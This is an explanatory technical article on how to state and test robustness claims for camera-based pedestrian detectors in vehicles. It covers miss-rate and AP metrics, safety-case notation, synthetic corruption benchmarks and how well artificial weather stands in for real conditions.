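# Robustness claims for pedestrian detectors under image corruptions, bad weather and adversarial patches

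## What a pedestrian detector does and what a robustness claim says about it

A pedestrian detector is a model that draws boxes around people in a camera image and gives each box a confidence score. Carmakers use such detectors in driver-assistance systems, and self-driving vehicles need them to decide when to slow down or stop. Today's detectors are deep neural networks trained on large collections of street images in which human annotators have already drawn the boxes. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes one such collection, with about 238,200 hand-labelled people in 47,300 images from 31 European cities. Braun and colleagues wrote that detecting about 90% of people is acceptable for driver assistance as long as there are essentially no false alarms. A fully self-driving vehicle has to do much better, because no driver is there to notice the people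 the detector misses.

Robustness is the ability to keep detecting people when conditions get worse. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) defines it, following an IEEE software engineering glossary, as the degree to which a system works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful surroundings. For a detector in a car, those surroundings include fog, rain, darkness, motion blur and a scratched lens, and may include printed patterns designed to hide a person from it. Because robustness is a matter of degree, "the detector is robust" is no use in an argument about safety until it is clear how often the detector may fail, in which conditions and at which settings.

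### From camera frame to reported pedestrian

For each frame, the network returns many more boxes than there are people, often several around the same person, each with a score between 0 and 1. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box where several overlap heavily. After that, the confidence threshold removes every box that scores below it. The remaining boxes are the detector's output, which other software uses to follow people from frame to frame and to decide whether to brake.

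A detector can lose a pedestrian at any of these steps. Braun and colleagues found cases where two people stood so close together that non-maximum suppression deleted one of them as a duplicate. People are lost more routinely at the threshold, which an engineer has to choose because training does not set it. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained 44 detectors from four designs. For each detector, they looked for the highest threshold that kept the number of missed nearby pedestrians to a minimum. That threshold varied greatly, even between training runs of the same design, so a setting that suits one trained copy may be wrong for another.

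To count mistakes, testers run the detector on labelled images and match its boxes to the annotators' boxes. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that the two boxes share / total area that they cover together

Pedestrian benchmarks normally accept a match at an IoU of 0.5. This is fairly lenient, since a box of the right size can sit a third of its width to one side and still reach 0.5. Each person can match only one box, so a second box on the same person counts as a false positive. A person with no matching box counts as a miss. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, match boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU. Two miss rates are comparable only if the testers matched boxes in the same way.

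### Trading misses against false alarms

Two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold:

miss rate = missed people / all labelled people

false positives per image = boxes that match nobody / number of images

Lowering the threshold lets more boxes through, so misses fall and false positives rise. Suppose a test set has 100 images showing 50 pedestrians, and a detector produces these (invented) results:

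| Threshold | People found | People missed | False boxes | Miss rate | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 40% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 46 | 4 | 100 | 8% | 1.0 |

Every row describes the same detector, and which row is best depends on what the vehicle does with a false box. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 false positives per image as a reasonable working point for a real system. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) describes an example car whose camera takes 30 images a second. At that rate, 0.1 false positives per image means three false boxes every second, which later software has to filter out.

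Benchmarks usually boil the whole trade-off down to one number. The log-average miss rate takes the miss rate at nine reference values between 0.01 and 1 false positive per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and forms their geometric mean:

log-average miss rate = exp( (1/9) × Σ ln(miss rate at each reference value) )

If we use only the three rows above instead of nine, the result is the cube root of 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.08, or about 18.6%.

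The other common summary, average precision (AP), needs two more terms. Recall is the share of people found, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real person. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give AP as a sum over thresholds, from strict to lenient, in which each gain in recall counts in proportion to the precision at that point:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

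In the example, recall climbs from 0.60 to 0.80 to 0.92 while precision drops from 0.97 to 0.80 to 0.32, which gives an AP of about 0.78. (Braun and colleagues use a slightly different formula that averages precision over eleven recall levels, so AP values from different benchmarks may not match either.)

As *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out, AP depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't indicate which threshold to use in practice. This is a serious weakness when measuring robustness. Suppose fog lowers every score without changing the order, so that a box that scored 0.8 now scores 0.5. AP is still 0.78, so by that measure the detector is perfectly robust to this fog. But a car that uses a threshold of 0.5 now gets the results in the top row instead of the middle one, and it misses 40% of people instead of 20%.

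Something similar happens with real images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) set a 20% limit on the share of labelled objects, not only pedestrians, that a standard detector, YOLOv8x, could miss. On DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all weather. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought the figure to between 18.8% and 19.4% in all of them, with 1.6 to 6.2 false positives per image. On BDD100K, a large driving dataset, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night when it used a threshold tuned on clear days. Getting back under 20% meant accepting 43 to 117 false positives per image, too many for any braking system to act on directly.

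Taylor and colleagues propose to quantify this trade-off. If avoiding one miss is worth λ false alarms and a box has probability p of being real, keeping the box adds 1 − p false alarms on average, and deleting it is as bad as adding λp false alarms. Keeping it is better when p is at least 1/(1 + λ). Someone who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss should therefore keep every box with at least a 10% chance of being real.

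A single miss rate also doesn't show which people the detector missed. Feifel and colleagues calculated that a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road needs about 22 metres to stop, and they used that distance to separate nearby pedestrians from distant ones. Only 348 of the roughly 2,500 people in their test set were both clearly visible and that close. The standard benchmark score mostly reflected people further away. One design had a clearly worse log-average miss rate than the leader (11.6% against 9.1%), but came close to it on nearby pedestrians when false positives excluded boxes that were merely misplaced around a real person. When Ceccarelli and Montecchi gave more weight to objects on a collision course, the top detectors in the usual ranking of nine were no longer the preferable ones in several settings.

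The summary scores are still a fair way to compare designs before anyone has picked a threshold. A test meant to support a safety argument also needs the miss rate at a stated threshold, which some researchers report. For example, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) gives miss rates for separate groups of pedestrians at thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

### Weather, worn cameras and attackers

The things that can disturb a detector fall into three groups. The most familiar is natural conditions, which include fog, rain, snow, low sun and darkness. Braun and colleagues note that night images suffer from low contrast, lost colour and motion blur all at once. Another group is sensor faults and wear, such as scratched lenses and electronic noise. Gauerhof and colleagues set separate requirements for these two groups, one covering every situation the car may meet and the other covering failures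 of its own components. Both kinds of change are corruptions, meaning that nobody designed them to fool the detector.

Unlike image corruptions and bad weather, an attack is designed to defeat the detector. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to make a detector fail on whatever carries it. Adversarial clothing spreads such a pattern over a garment so that it works from many angles.

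The difference matters because corruptions have a frequency. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, use the idea of an operational profile, which gives the probability Op(x) that the system will meet each possible input x. The chance of failure on a random input is then the total probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

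probability of failure = Σ Op(x), over every x where the network's answer is wrong

Suppose 2% of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, and its detector misses 30% of people in fog and 5% otherwise. Overall it misses 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 5%, or 5.5%, and fog accounts for 0.6 percentage points of that. An engineer can look up how often fog occurs in a region, and fog does not become more common because a detector handles it badly. The same is true of scratches and failing pixels, whose rates a manufacturer can in principle measure.

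An attack has no such weight, because the attacker searches for inputs that the network gets wrong, however rare they would be by chance, and puts one in front of the camera. A pattern that would never occur naturally adds nothing to the sum above until an attacker prints it.

The frequency of attacks can also be estimated by counting the people who wear adversarial clothing, but past counts are a poor guide to future ones because the count depends on the detector. If a pattern that defeats the detector in a popular car appears online, the number could go from zero to hundreds in a week, and a new defence could push attackers to a new pattern just as quickly. Testers of attacks therefore start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can change, how much of the scene the pattern may cover and what the attacker knows about the detector. Within those limits, the result that matters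 is the worst one an attacker could find, and an average over random patterns is a poor estimate of it.

Natural disturbances also change in frequency and can persist across many frames. Zhao and colleagues call changes in the operational profile a major challenge for any argument from field experience, and the mathematics they build on treats successive inputs as independent. But fog lasts for many minutes, and a scratch stays on the lens. The example system of Gauerhof and colleagues ignores changes that last a single frame, so scattered misses do little harm. A fog bank or a scratch can hide the same person in frame after frame, which is far more dangerous at the same average miss rate. Data on lens wear may not exist at all. Gauerhof and colleagues had neither a validated model of it nor test images from worn cameras, so they could not assess the requirement that covers it.

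### The safety case and its notation

A frequency only makes sense for a particular kind of driving. Engineers describe this with an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of road, weather, light and speed in which a driving function is meant to work. Gauerhof and colleagues use an example car whose ODD is UK roads in daylight with variable weather. Outside its ODD, the car has to fall back to a safe state or hand control to a driver, so the detector does not have to work there. Leaving snow or night driving out of the ODD can therefore make the detector's task easier, but only if the vehicle reliably detects when it has left the permitted conditions. An ODD can also be vague, as with "variable weather", which covers anything from drizzle to dense fog.

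The ODD is one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many safety cases are diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the England-based Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the symbols. The elements below are the ones that matter for robustness.

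| Element | What it is | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A rectangle that holds one claim | "The detector meets its miss-rate limit in fog" |
| Strategy | A parallelogram that explains how lower goals support a higher one | "Argument over each weather condition in the ODD" |
| Context | A statement or reference that limits the scope of a claim | "ODD specification" |
| Assumption | An oval marked "A", with a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | "The camera is correctly focused" |
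| Solution | A circle that refers to an item of evidence | "Fog test report, section 4" |
| Undeveloped goal | A goal with a hollow diamond at its lower edge, for a claim that the author has deliberately left without an argument | "The detector meets its miss-rate limit with a scratched lens" |
| Away goal | A rectangle with a line across its lower half, which repeats a claim from another part of the safety case and names that part | "The brakes stop the car within 22 metres" (module: Braking) |

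Solid-headed arrows lead from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to context and assumptions. A goal may also have a mark that means "to be supported by contract", which is used when another module is supposed to supply the argument but the diagram does not yet show which one.

An assumption, an undeveloped goal and an away goal can all contain the same sentence, so a hurried reader could confuse them, but they commit the author to very different positions. If "no one will attack the camera" is an assumption, everything beneath it in the argument relies on it being true. If it is an undeveloped goal, the argument visibly lacks support for it. If it is an away goal, the author is claiming that the security module contains an argument for it.

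A hollow diamond marks a goal whose argument is missing, but it doesn't show why. In their top-level argument, Zhao and colleagues group robustness with interpretability and other properties in an undeveloped goal, and say they left the argument out for lack of space. A complete diagram doesn't prove anything by itself either. SCSC states that the notation only documents an argument, and that readers still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

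### Writing a robustness claim in full

"The detector is robust to fog" would fit nicely into a GSN rectangle. It would also be nearly empty. SCSC warns against words such as "normal", "appropriate" and "effective" unless the author attaches a definition that someone can check, and "robust" belongs in the same company. A bounded robustness claim spells out what the word leaves open. Here is one with invented numbers:

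> At a confidence threshold of 0.35, this version of the detector misses at most 5% of unobstructed pedestrians within 22 metres of the car and reports at most 0.1 false positives per image, with matches at an IoU of 0.5. These limits apply in fog with a visibility of 100 to 500 metres, on UK urban roads in daylight at up to 30 km/h. Test data support both limits at 95% confidence.

| Part of the claim | Here | What could go wrong without it |
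|---|---|---|
| Disturbance set | Fog | A reader takes the claim to cover rain or spray |
| Range | Visibility of 100 to 500 m | Tests in thin haze would be enough |
| ODD | UK urban roads, daylight, up to 30 km/h | The claim covers night fog that nobody tested |
| Metric | Miss rate for nearby people, with limits on false positives and a matching rule | A good AP hides a bad miss rate |
| Threshold | 0.35 | The car runs at a different setting from the test |
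| Confidence | 95% | A few lucky images would be enough |

The range needs a physical unit or at least a repeatable scale. Fang and colleagues applied 20 levels of noise and 10 levels of brightness to each of their surveillance video sequences. A detector might well work at the mildest noise level and fail at the strongest, and readers could not tell from "robust to noise" at which level it starts to fail.

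The work of Fang and colleagues also shows why the metric should be an absolute limit. They score stability by how little a detector's accuracy changes as the picture gets worse. A detector that misses most people in clear weather, and just as many in noise, is perfectly stable by that measure. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting accuracy on clean video. But a detector that already misses most people in clear weather could still meet a claim that promised only "no more than a 10% drop in fog".

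A claim needs a confidence level because a finite test only estimates a detector's true miss rate, even if that rate is fixed in a given condition. Zhao and colleagues separate uncertainty in the world from uncertainty in the assessor's beliefs. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of detecting 59 pedestrians out of 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A test of 59 pedestrians with no misses therefore supports an upper limit of 5% on the miss rate at 95% confidence. A 1% limit requires 299 pedestrians with no misses. Of the 44 detectors that Feifel and colleagues trained, 37 missed none of the 348 nearby pedestrians at a very low threshold of 0.01. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only miss rates above about 0.9% for each of them.

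The calculation also assumes that the people are drawn independently from the conditions in the claim. Thirty consecutive frames of one man at a crossing are closer to one observation than to thirty. Partly for this reason, Braun and colleagues kept only every 80th frame of their recordings, or one every four seconds.

Not every guarantee takes the form of a confidence level. Taylor and colleagues set their thresholds with conformal risk control, a method that uses labelled images from one kind of weather to bound the average share of objects missed in new images of the same kind. If R is the average share missed over n labelled images, they pick the highest threshold for which

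(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 20%

The added 1 treats the next, unseen image as if the detector missed everything in it, so the threshold has to be more cautious when n is small. The bound holds on average over possible calibration sets and test images, which is a weaker guarantee than 95% confidence in the particular threshold used in the car. It also requires new images to be statistically similar to the calibration images, and fog denser than any in the calibration set would break that condition.

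A claim can be bounded so tightly that it is no longer useful. SCSC gives the example of "some hazards have been identified", which is easy to support but of no interest. If a detector meets its limit only between 480 and 500 metres of visibility, a claim restricted to that range is true but has the same problem. When the evidence falls short, SCSC advises narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports and then rechecking every higher goal that relied on the wider version. If the fog tests stop at 200 metres of visibility, either the ODD stops there too or the goal "safe in all weather in the ODD" is no longer supported.

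A robustness claim about attacks has much the same form, but it specifies a threat model instead of a disturbance and its range. For example, it might cover printed patches up to 40 by 40 centimetres, worn on the chest, from an attacker who has a copy of the detector. The confidence level is harder to apply to attacks, because the next attacker's pattern is not a random draw from the tested patterns.

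## Tests on artificially corrupted images

To check a claim about fog, testers need labelled pictures of pedestrians in fog, preferably at several densities. The cheapest way to get them is to apply a fog filter to clear street images on which annotators have already drawn boxes around the pedestrians. The filter doesn't change where the pedestrians are, so the boxes still apply. Testers run the detector on the filtered images, repeat this with stronger filters and plot how the score falls as the fog thickens. Everything else in the scene stays the same, so the filter must be responsible for the fall.

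A fog filter lets testers compare a detector's results on the same scene with and without fog. Recordings of real fog don't allow this, because the traffic and pedestrians have changed by the time the fog arrives. But the filter is only as accurate as its designer's model of fog, so a detector that copes with the filter may still fail in real fog.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied this method to object detectors as a standard test. They took 15 corruptions from a test for image classifiers, which name the object in a picture without drawing a box around it, and adapted them to images of any size. Each corruption has five severity levels, so each test image has 75 corrupted versions.

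| Group | Corruptions | Possible cause in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Sensor electronics, too little light, faulty pixels |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion blur, zoom blur | Badly focused lens, misted window, movement of the camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Weather and strong light |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Flat light, low resolution, compressed video (elastic distortion has no obvious cause) |

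If P(c,s) is the detector's score with corruption c at severity s, the mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average over all 75 combinations:

mPC = (1/15) × Σ over corruptions [ (1/5) × Σ over severities P(c,s) ]

The relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that remains:

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

The score P is a form of AP. On COCO (everyday photographs) and Cityscapes (street scenes), it is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a loosely fitting box can lower the score even if it is on the right person. On the older PASCAL VOC photographs, a box needs an IoU of only 0.5 to count as a match.

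| Detector | Test images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | COCO | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | Cityscapes | 37.5 | 11.7 | 31.1% |

On street scenes, the two detectors kept only about a third of their clean scores. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. Small objects are usually far away, and Feifel and colleagues found that a benchmark score can mostly reflect people beyond the stopping distance. The fall from 36.4 to 12.2 also covers cars, bicycles and other classes, so although it is a good reason to worry about pedestrians at 22 metres, it doesn't measure how often the detectors miss them.

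In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner tested detection of people only, applying the same corruptions to photographs of crowds. The AP of their detector, YOLOv3, fell from 43.5 to 25.3, about 58% of its original value.

Newer detectors do better on corrupted images but still lose much of their accuracy. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), Faster R-CNN scored 37.6 on clean COCO images and 17.5 on corrupted ones, while YOLOv8s, a design from 2023, scored 46.1 and 25.5. If YOLOv8s had lost the same proportion as Faster R-CNN, it would have scored 21.5 on the corrupted images, so about half of its eight-point lead there comes from its higher accuracy on clean images.

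*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports the same steady decline with rising severity for YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR. It also compares these robustness-test corruptions with distortions from image-quality research, which are meant to look plausible to a viewer. The robustness-test corruptions generally lowered performance more, so the size of a reported loss depends partly on which filters the testers used. In *VLOD-TTA* (2025), YOLO-World, which looks for objects that a user names in text, scored close to zero under strong noise and pixelation.

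### What an average hides

Suppose two detectors both score 40 on clear images and then produce these (invented) results:

| | Rain | Snow | Fog | Darkness | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 38 | 34 | 22 | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| Detector B | 26 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 24 | 22 |

Both detectors have a mean performance under corruption (mPC) of 24 and a relative performance under corruption (rPC) of 60%, but detector A detects almost no pedestrians at night. The choice between them therefore depends on the operational design domain (ODD) and can't be made from the mean alone. If the ODD allows only daylight driving, A is the better choice because it averages 31 over the other three conditions, compared with 25 for the other detector. If the ODD includes night driving, A is unusable.

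One remedy is to report the worst case as well. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the lowest score across all corruptions at a given severity. This measure separates the detectors in the example. But the lowest score may come from a corruption outside the ODD or a rare one, so a safety argument still needs the score for each corruption.

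The mean also gives every corruption the same weight, so JPEG compression counts as much as fog, and the three kinds of noise together make up a fifth of the total. These weights don't reflect how often each corruption occurs in real driving. A detector's mPC therefore doesn't estimate how often it will fail on the road, even if every filter is perfectly realistic.

A detector's relative score can fall even when it performs better on both clean and corrupted images. This happened in an experiment by Michaelis and colleagues, who repainted training images in the style of randomly chosen paintings so that the detector would rely less on surface texture. On Cityscapes, a detector trained only on repainted images scored 28.5 on clean images and 14.7 on corrupted ones. A detector trained on both ordinary and repainted images scored 36.3 and 17.2, but its rPC was lower (47.4% against 51.5%) because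 its improvement was proportionally larger on clean images. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC and report rPC as additional information.

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) found a collapse like detector A's when they tested detectors that search for missing people in drone images. They chose each detector's threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, as a search team would have to. On staged rescue scenes with 1,097 people, YOLOv11 missed 10.9% of them in clear images, 14.5% in the heaviest artificial rain and 100% in the darkest of three low-light settings.

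That setting cuts the light to about 1/22 of the original, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to dim dusk. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the detector's AP, which covers all thresholds, was also zero. Two more training runs with different random seeds gave the same result. A tester could not have predicted this failure from the rain result alone.

A detector's results in one condition can be a poor guide to its results in another, even when the two look alike. Artificial smoke and dust reduced image contrast by almost the same amount, but YOLOv11 found 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust. Some corruptions mostly affect false positives rather than missed people. With strong glare from water, Faster R-CNN's false positives rose from 33 to 655 over 862 images, or from 0.04 to 0.76 per image.

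People look different from the air, so none of these rates applies to a detector in a car, but the need to test each condition in an ODD separately does carry over. Even "blur" may be too broad for a single test. *WiSE-OD* (2025) compares several ways of training detectors for infrared cameras, an obvious candidate for night driving. At the strongest severity on LLVIP, a set of images with labelled pedestrians, the best scores were 90 with defocus blur and 87 with motion blur, but only 27 with zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards the scene.

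### Haze and blur that depend on distance

Real haze hides distant people more than near ones. The fog among the 15 corruptions is a flat overlay that ignores distance. A better model mixes the true colour of each point with the colour of the haze:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here J is the colour on a clear day, A the colour of the haze, d the distance in metres and β the density of the haze. The factor t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. With β = 0.02 per metre, t is 64% for a pedestrian 22 metres away and 14% for one at 100 metres.

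To use this formula, testers need to know the distance of every point in the image. In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues got these distances from stereo cameras, which take two pictures side by side so that depth can be calculated from the differences. They used the distances to simulate haze and defocus, since an object's blur depends on how far it is from the distance at which the lens is focused. They found that some changes a viewer would barely notice caused catastrophic drops in the performance of person detectors.

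Pezzementi and colleagues measured those drops in a way that is particularly useful for a safety argument. For each labelled person, they took the score of the matching box and worked out how many false positives per image the detector would produce with its threshold at that score. In the worst examples for one detector, MS-CNN, under moderate blur and haze, this rate rose by three to five orders of magnitude. If detecting a person had previously meant accepting one false box in 1,000 images, it would then mean accepting between 1 and 100 false boxes per image. These examples are the images with the largest changes, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. They do show that a person's score can fall far below any usable threshold even when the picture looks almost unchanged.

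Haze based on distance has another advantage, which is that its severity has a physical unit. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, and in this model that distance is about 3/β. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds such haze to the original street scenes at three densities:

| β (per metre) | Approximate visibility | AP | Share of clean score |
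|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | – | 36.4 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 30.2 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 25.1 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 18.7 | 51% |

An engineer can compare these densities with weather records and the range in a bounded claim, such as visibility of 100 to 500 metres. The table stops at 150 metres, so it couldn't cover that whole range. It would also need miss rates for nearby pedestrians, who keep much more of their contrast than distant ones.

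### Severity without a unit

Most corruptions have no such scale. "Motion blur, severity 3" is one of five software settings that the filter's designers picked. Michaelis and colleagues found that the amount of pixel change doesn't work as a measure of severity. Fog and brightness alter every pixel but leave shapes intact, whereas impulse noise does great damage by altering only a few pixels. Across the 15 corruptions, Faster R-CNN kept slightly more of its score when the pixel change was larger (a correlation of 0.45).

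The effect of a corruption also depends on the size of the people in the image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled their blur and rain with the size of the frame. Their strongest blur smeared a point across 100 pixels in one dataset and 16 in the other, although most people in both were of similar size in pixels. In the heaviest rain, labelled "severity 3" in both datasets, YOLOv11 found 6% of people in the first and 86% in the second. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test for software that counts people in crowds, avoids this mismatch by scaling its corruptions to the typical spacing between heads in each image.

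Testers also have to choose a maximum filter strength, because a strong enough filter erases the pedestrian completely while the label stays in place. The test then counts a miss when the detector doesn't find someone who is no longer in the picture.

### Limits based on human eyesight

Researchers at the University of Toronto and their partners have proposed requiring robustness up to the point where people start to fail. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues define a requirement by a type of image change, its range and a list of outputs that must stay the same. To demonstrate, they added noise too faint for people to notice to one street image. The detector YOLOv4 then mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed before. They say that no number of tests can prove that a detector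 meets a requirement, though one image is enough to show that it doesn't.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, then measured where people's limits lie. About 2,000 participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. Hu and colleagues expressed the strength of each change as

Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing formula for how much of the visible information in an image survives. Δv is therefore 0 for an image that has lost nothing and 1 for one that has lost everything. For each of eight types of change, they looked for the value of Δv at which people's accuracy became significantly worse than on the original pictures. This was 0.84 for frost, 0.91 for Gaussian noise and 0.98 for defocus. Up to that limit, a network's accuracy must not fall at all.

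None of the 13 image classifiers that they tested met these requirements at 95% confidence. This sounds worse than it is. To pass, a network had to satisfy

measured drop in accuracy + 1.645 × standard error ≤ 0

A network whose true accuracy was exactly the same on both sets of images would pass only about one time in 20, when luck made it look better on the corrupted ones. ResNet50, a standard classifier, had a measured drop of 0.45 percentage points under Gaussian noise with a standard error of 0.61, so the left side came to about 1.5 points and it failed. The same data support a perfectly respectable bounded claim, namely that noise within the human limit lowers this network's accuracy on this task by at most 1.5 points, at 95% confidence. A requirement with a small permitted drop would be more useful than one with none. (Some classifiers for tiny, low-resolution pictures missed by much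 more, up to 8 points.)

The follow-up study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), gives stronger evidence that the usual severity levels are a problem. It used 7,718 participants and 14 corruptions. Shen and colleagues examined the classifier test from which Michaelis and colleagues took their corruptions, and found that its five fixed severities cover only 33% to 59% of the range of Δv, depending on the corruption. For Gaussian noise, the fixed severities include almost nothing from the lower half of the range. Two classifiers with nearly equal scores on the fixed levels scored differently when Shen and colleagues sampled the whole range.

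Over that range, none of the 21 networks matched people's accuracy, and the gap was widest for blur. In very heavy Gaussian noise, the best three did better than people. Networks also reacted differently to kinds of noise that had the same effect on people, so a tester can't assume that results for one kind of noise apply to the others.

For a pedestrian detector, the human limit is best seen as a minimum. Unlike the severity levels 1 to 5, it gives a reason to stop testing at a certain severity. But drivers also fail to see people in fog, and a car that fails at the same point is no safer than they are in that respect. The measured limits also can't be copied directly into a requirement. The limit for frost was 0.84 with ordinary photographs and 0.61 with low-resolution ones, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with its own camera and with pedestrians at the distances that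 matter. Hu and colleagues left detection to future work. Because Δv has no physical unit, weather records don't show how often frost reaches 0.84, so the limit doesn't help with the operational profile.

### Corrupted lidar data

Many self-driving vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points instead of a picture. Testers can corrupt these clouds too, by shifting points at random to imitate an inaccurate or vibrating sensor, deleting points to imitate a failed laser, or adding false reflections from snowflakes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, applied 25 corruptions at six severities to 7,481 recorded scenes and tested eight detectors. Accuracy fell by 11.01% on average.

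This loss looks mild next to the camera results, but the two sets of corruptions have no common severity scale, so the comparison doesn't show that lidar detectors are more robust. Li and colleagues did check their weather models against real lidar data. They trained one network to recognise snow in that data and another to recognise fog, then tested both on the simulated versions. The check is weaker for fog because that network was only 80% accurate on real data, compared with 99% for the snow network.

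### Training on the test

Michaelis and colleagues forbid training on any of the 15 corruptions, but provide four others, including spatter and Gaussian blur, for development. The rule exists because networks learn to handle particular distortions very well. According to the review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), networks trained on one distortion became better than people at handling it but improved little or not at all on others.

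Partial overlap between the training alterations and the test corruptions can be easy to miss. Pavlitskaya and colleagues made their person detector more robust by finding altered images on which it did badly and adding them to its training data. The alterations included changes in brightness and contrast, which are also among the 15 corruptions, so an improvement on those two may only reflect training on similar changes.

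A carmaker has good reasons to ignore the rule. If the ODD includes fog, the detector should certainly train on fog, and artificial fog is easy to produce. But a high score on the same filter then mainly shows that the detector has learned the filter, so the fog claim needs other evidence. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, for example, retrained YOLOv11 with the two milder levels of artificial darkness and tested it on the darkest level, which they had left out of the training. The share of people it found rose from zero to 19%. On 300 real night images from drones, it found 2 of 759 people before the retraining and 4 afterwards. The real images showed lit city streets instead of open country, so darkness wasn't the only difficulty, but the retraining had clearly not solved the problem of detecting people at night.

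### How well filters stand in for weather

Agnihotri and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or person instead of drawing boxes, and which had all been trained on clear Cityscapes images. They scored each model on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then calculated how strongly the two scores correlated across the models.

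| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, with exceptions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison to argue against spending any effort on recording bad weather. The average may well be good enough for choosing between designs, but the table gives much weaker support for claims about a particular kind of weather. Results with the fog filter account for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog (the square of 0.349). The frost filter, which pastes pictures of ice over the scene, does better. The poor result for night is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

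A correlation also measures only the order of the models and the spacing between them. If every model scored 20 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, the correlation would still be perfect. A safety case needs the actual scores, which a filter can also approximate, at least after the fact. In *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), a detector scored an AP of 19.9 on Cityscapes images with the heaviest setting of a new rain filter, and 19.1 on real rain images from ACDC. Lighter settings lowered the AP less, and the real images were needed to identify the setting that matched. The real images also show different streets, so some of the loss that the filter reproduces may not be due to rain.

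*CrowdCC* fixes its settings in advance. At every severity, certain measurable features of its artificial rain and snow must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of their values in real photographs. This rules out unrealistically heavy rain, but *CrowdCC* notes that the check covers only appearance and doesn't establish that detectors that do well in artificial weather also do well in real weather.

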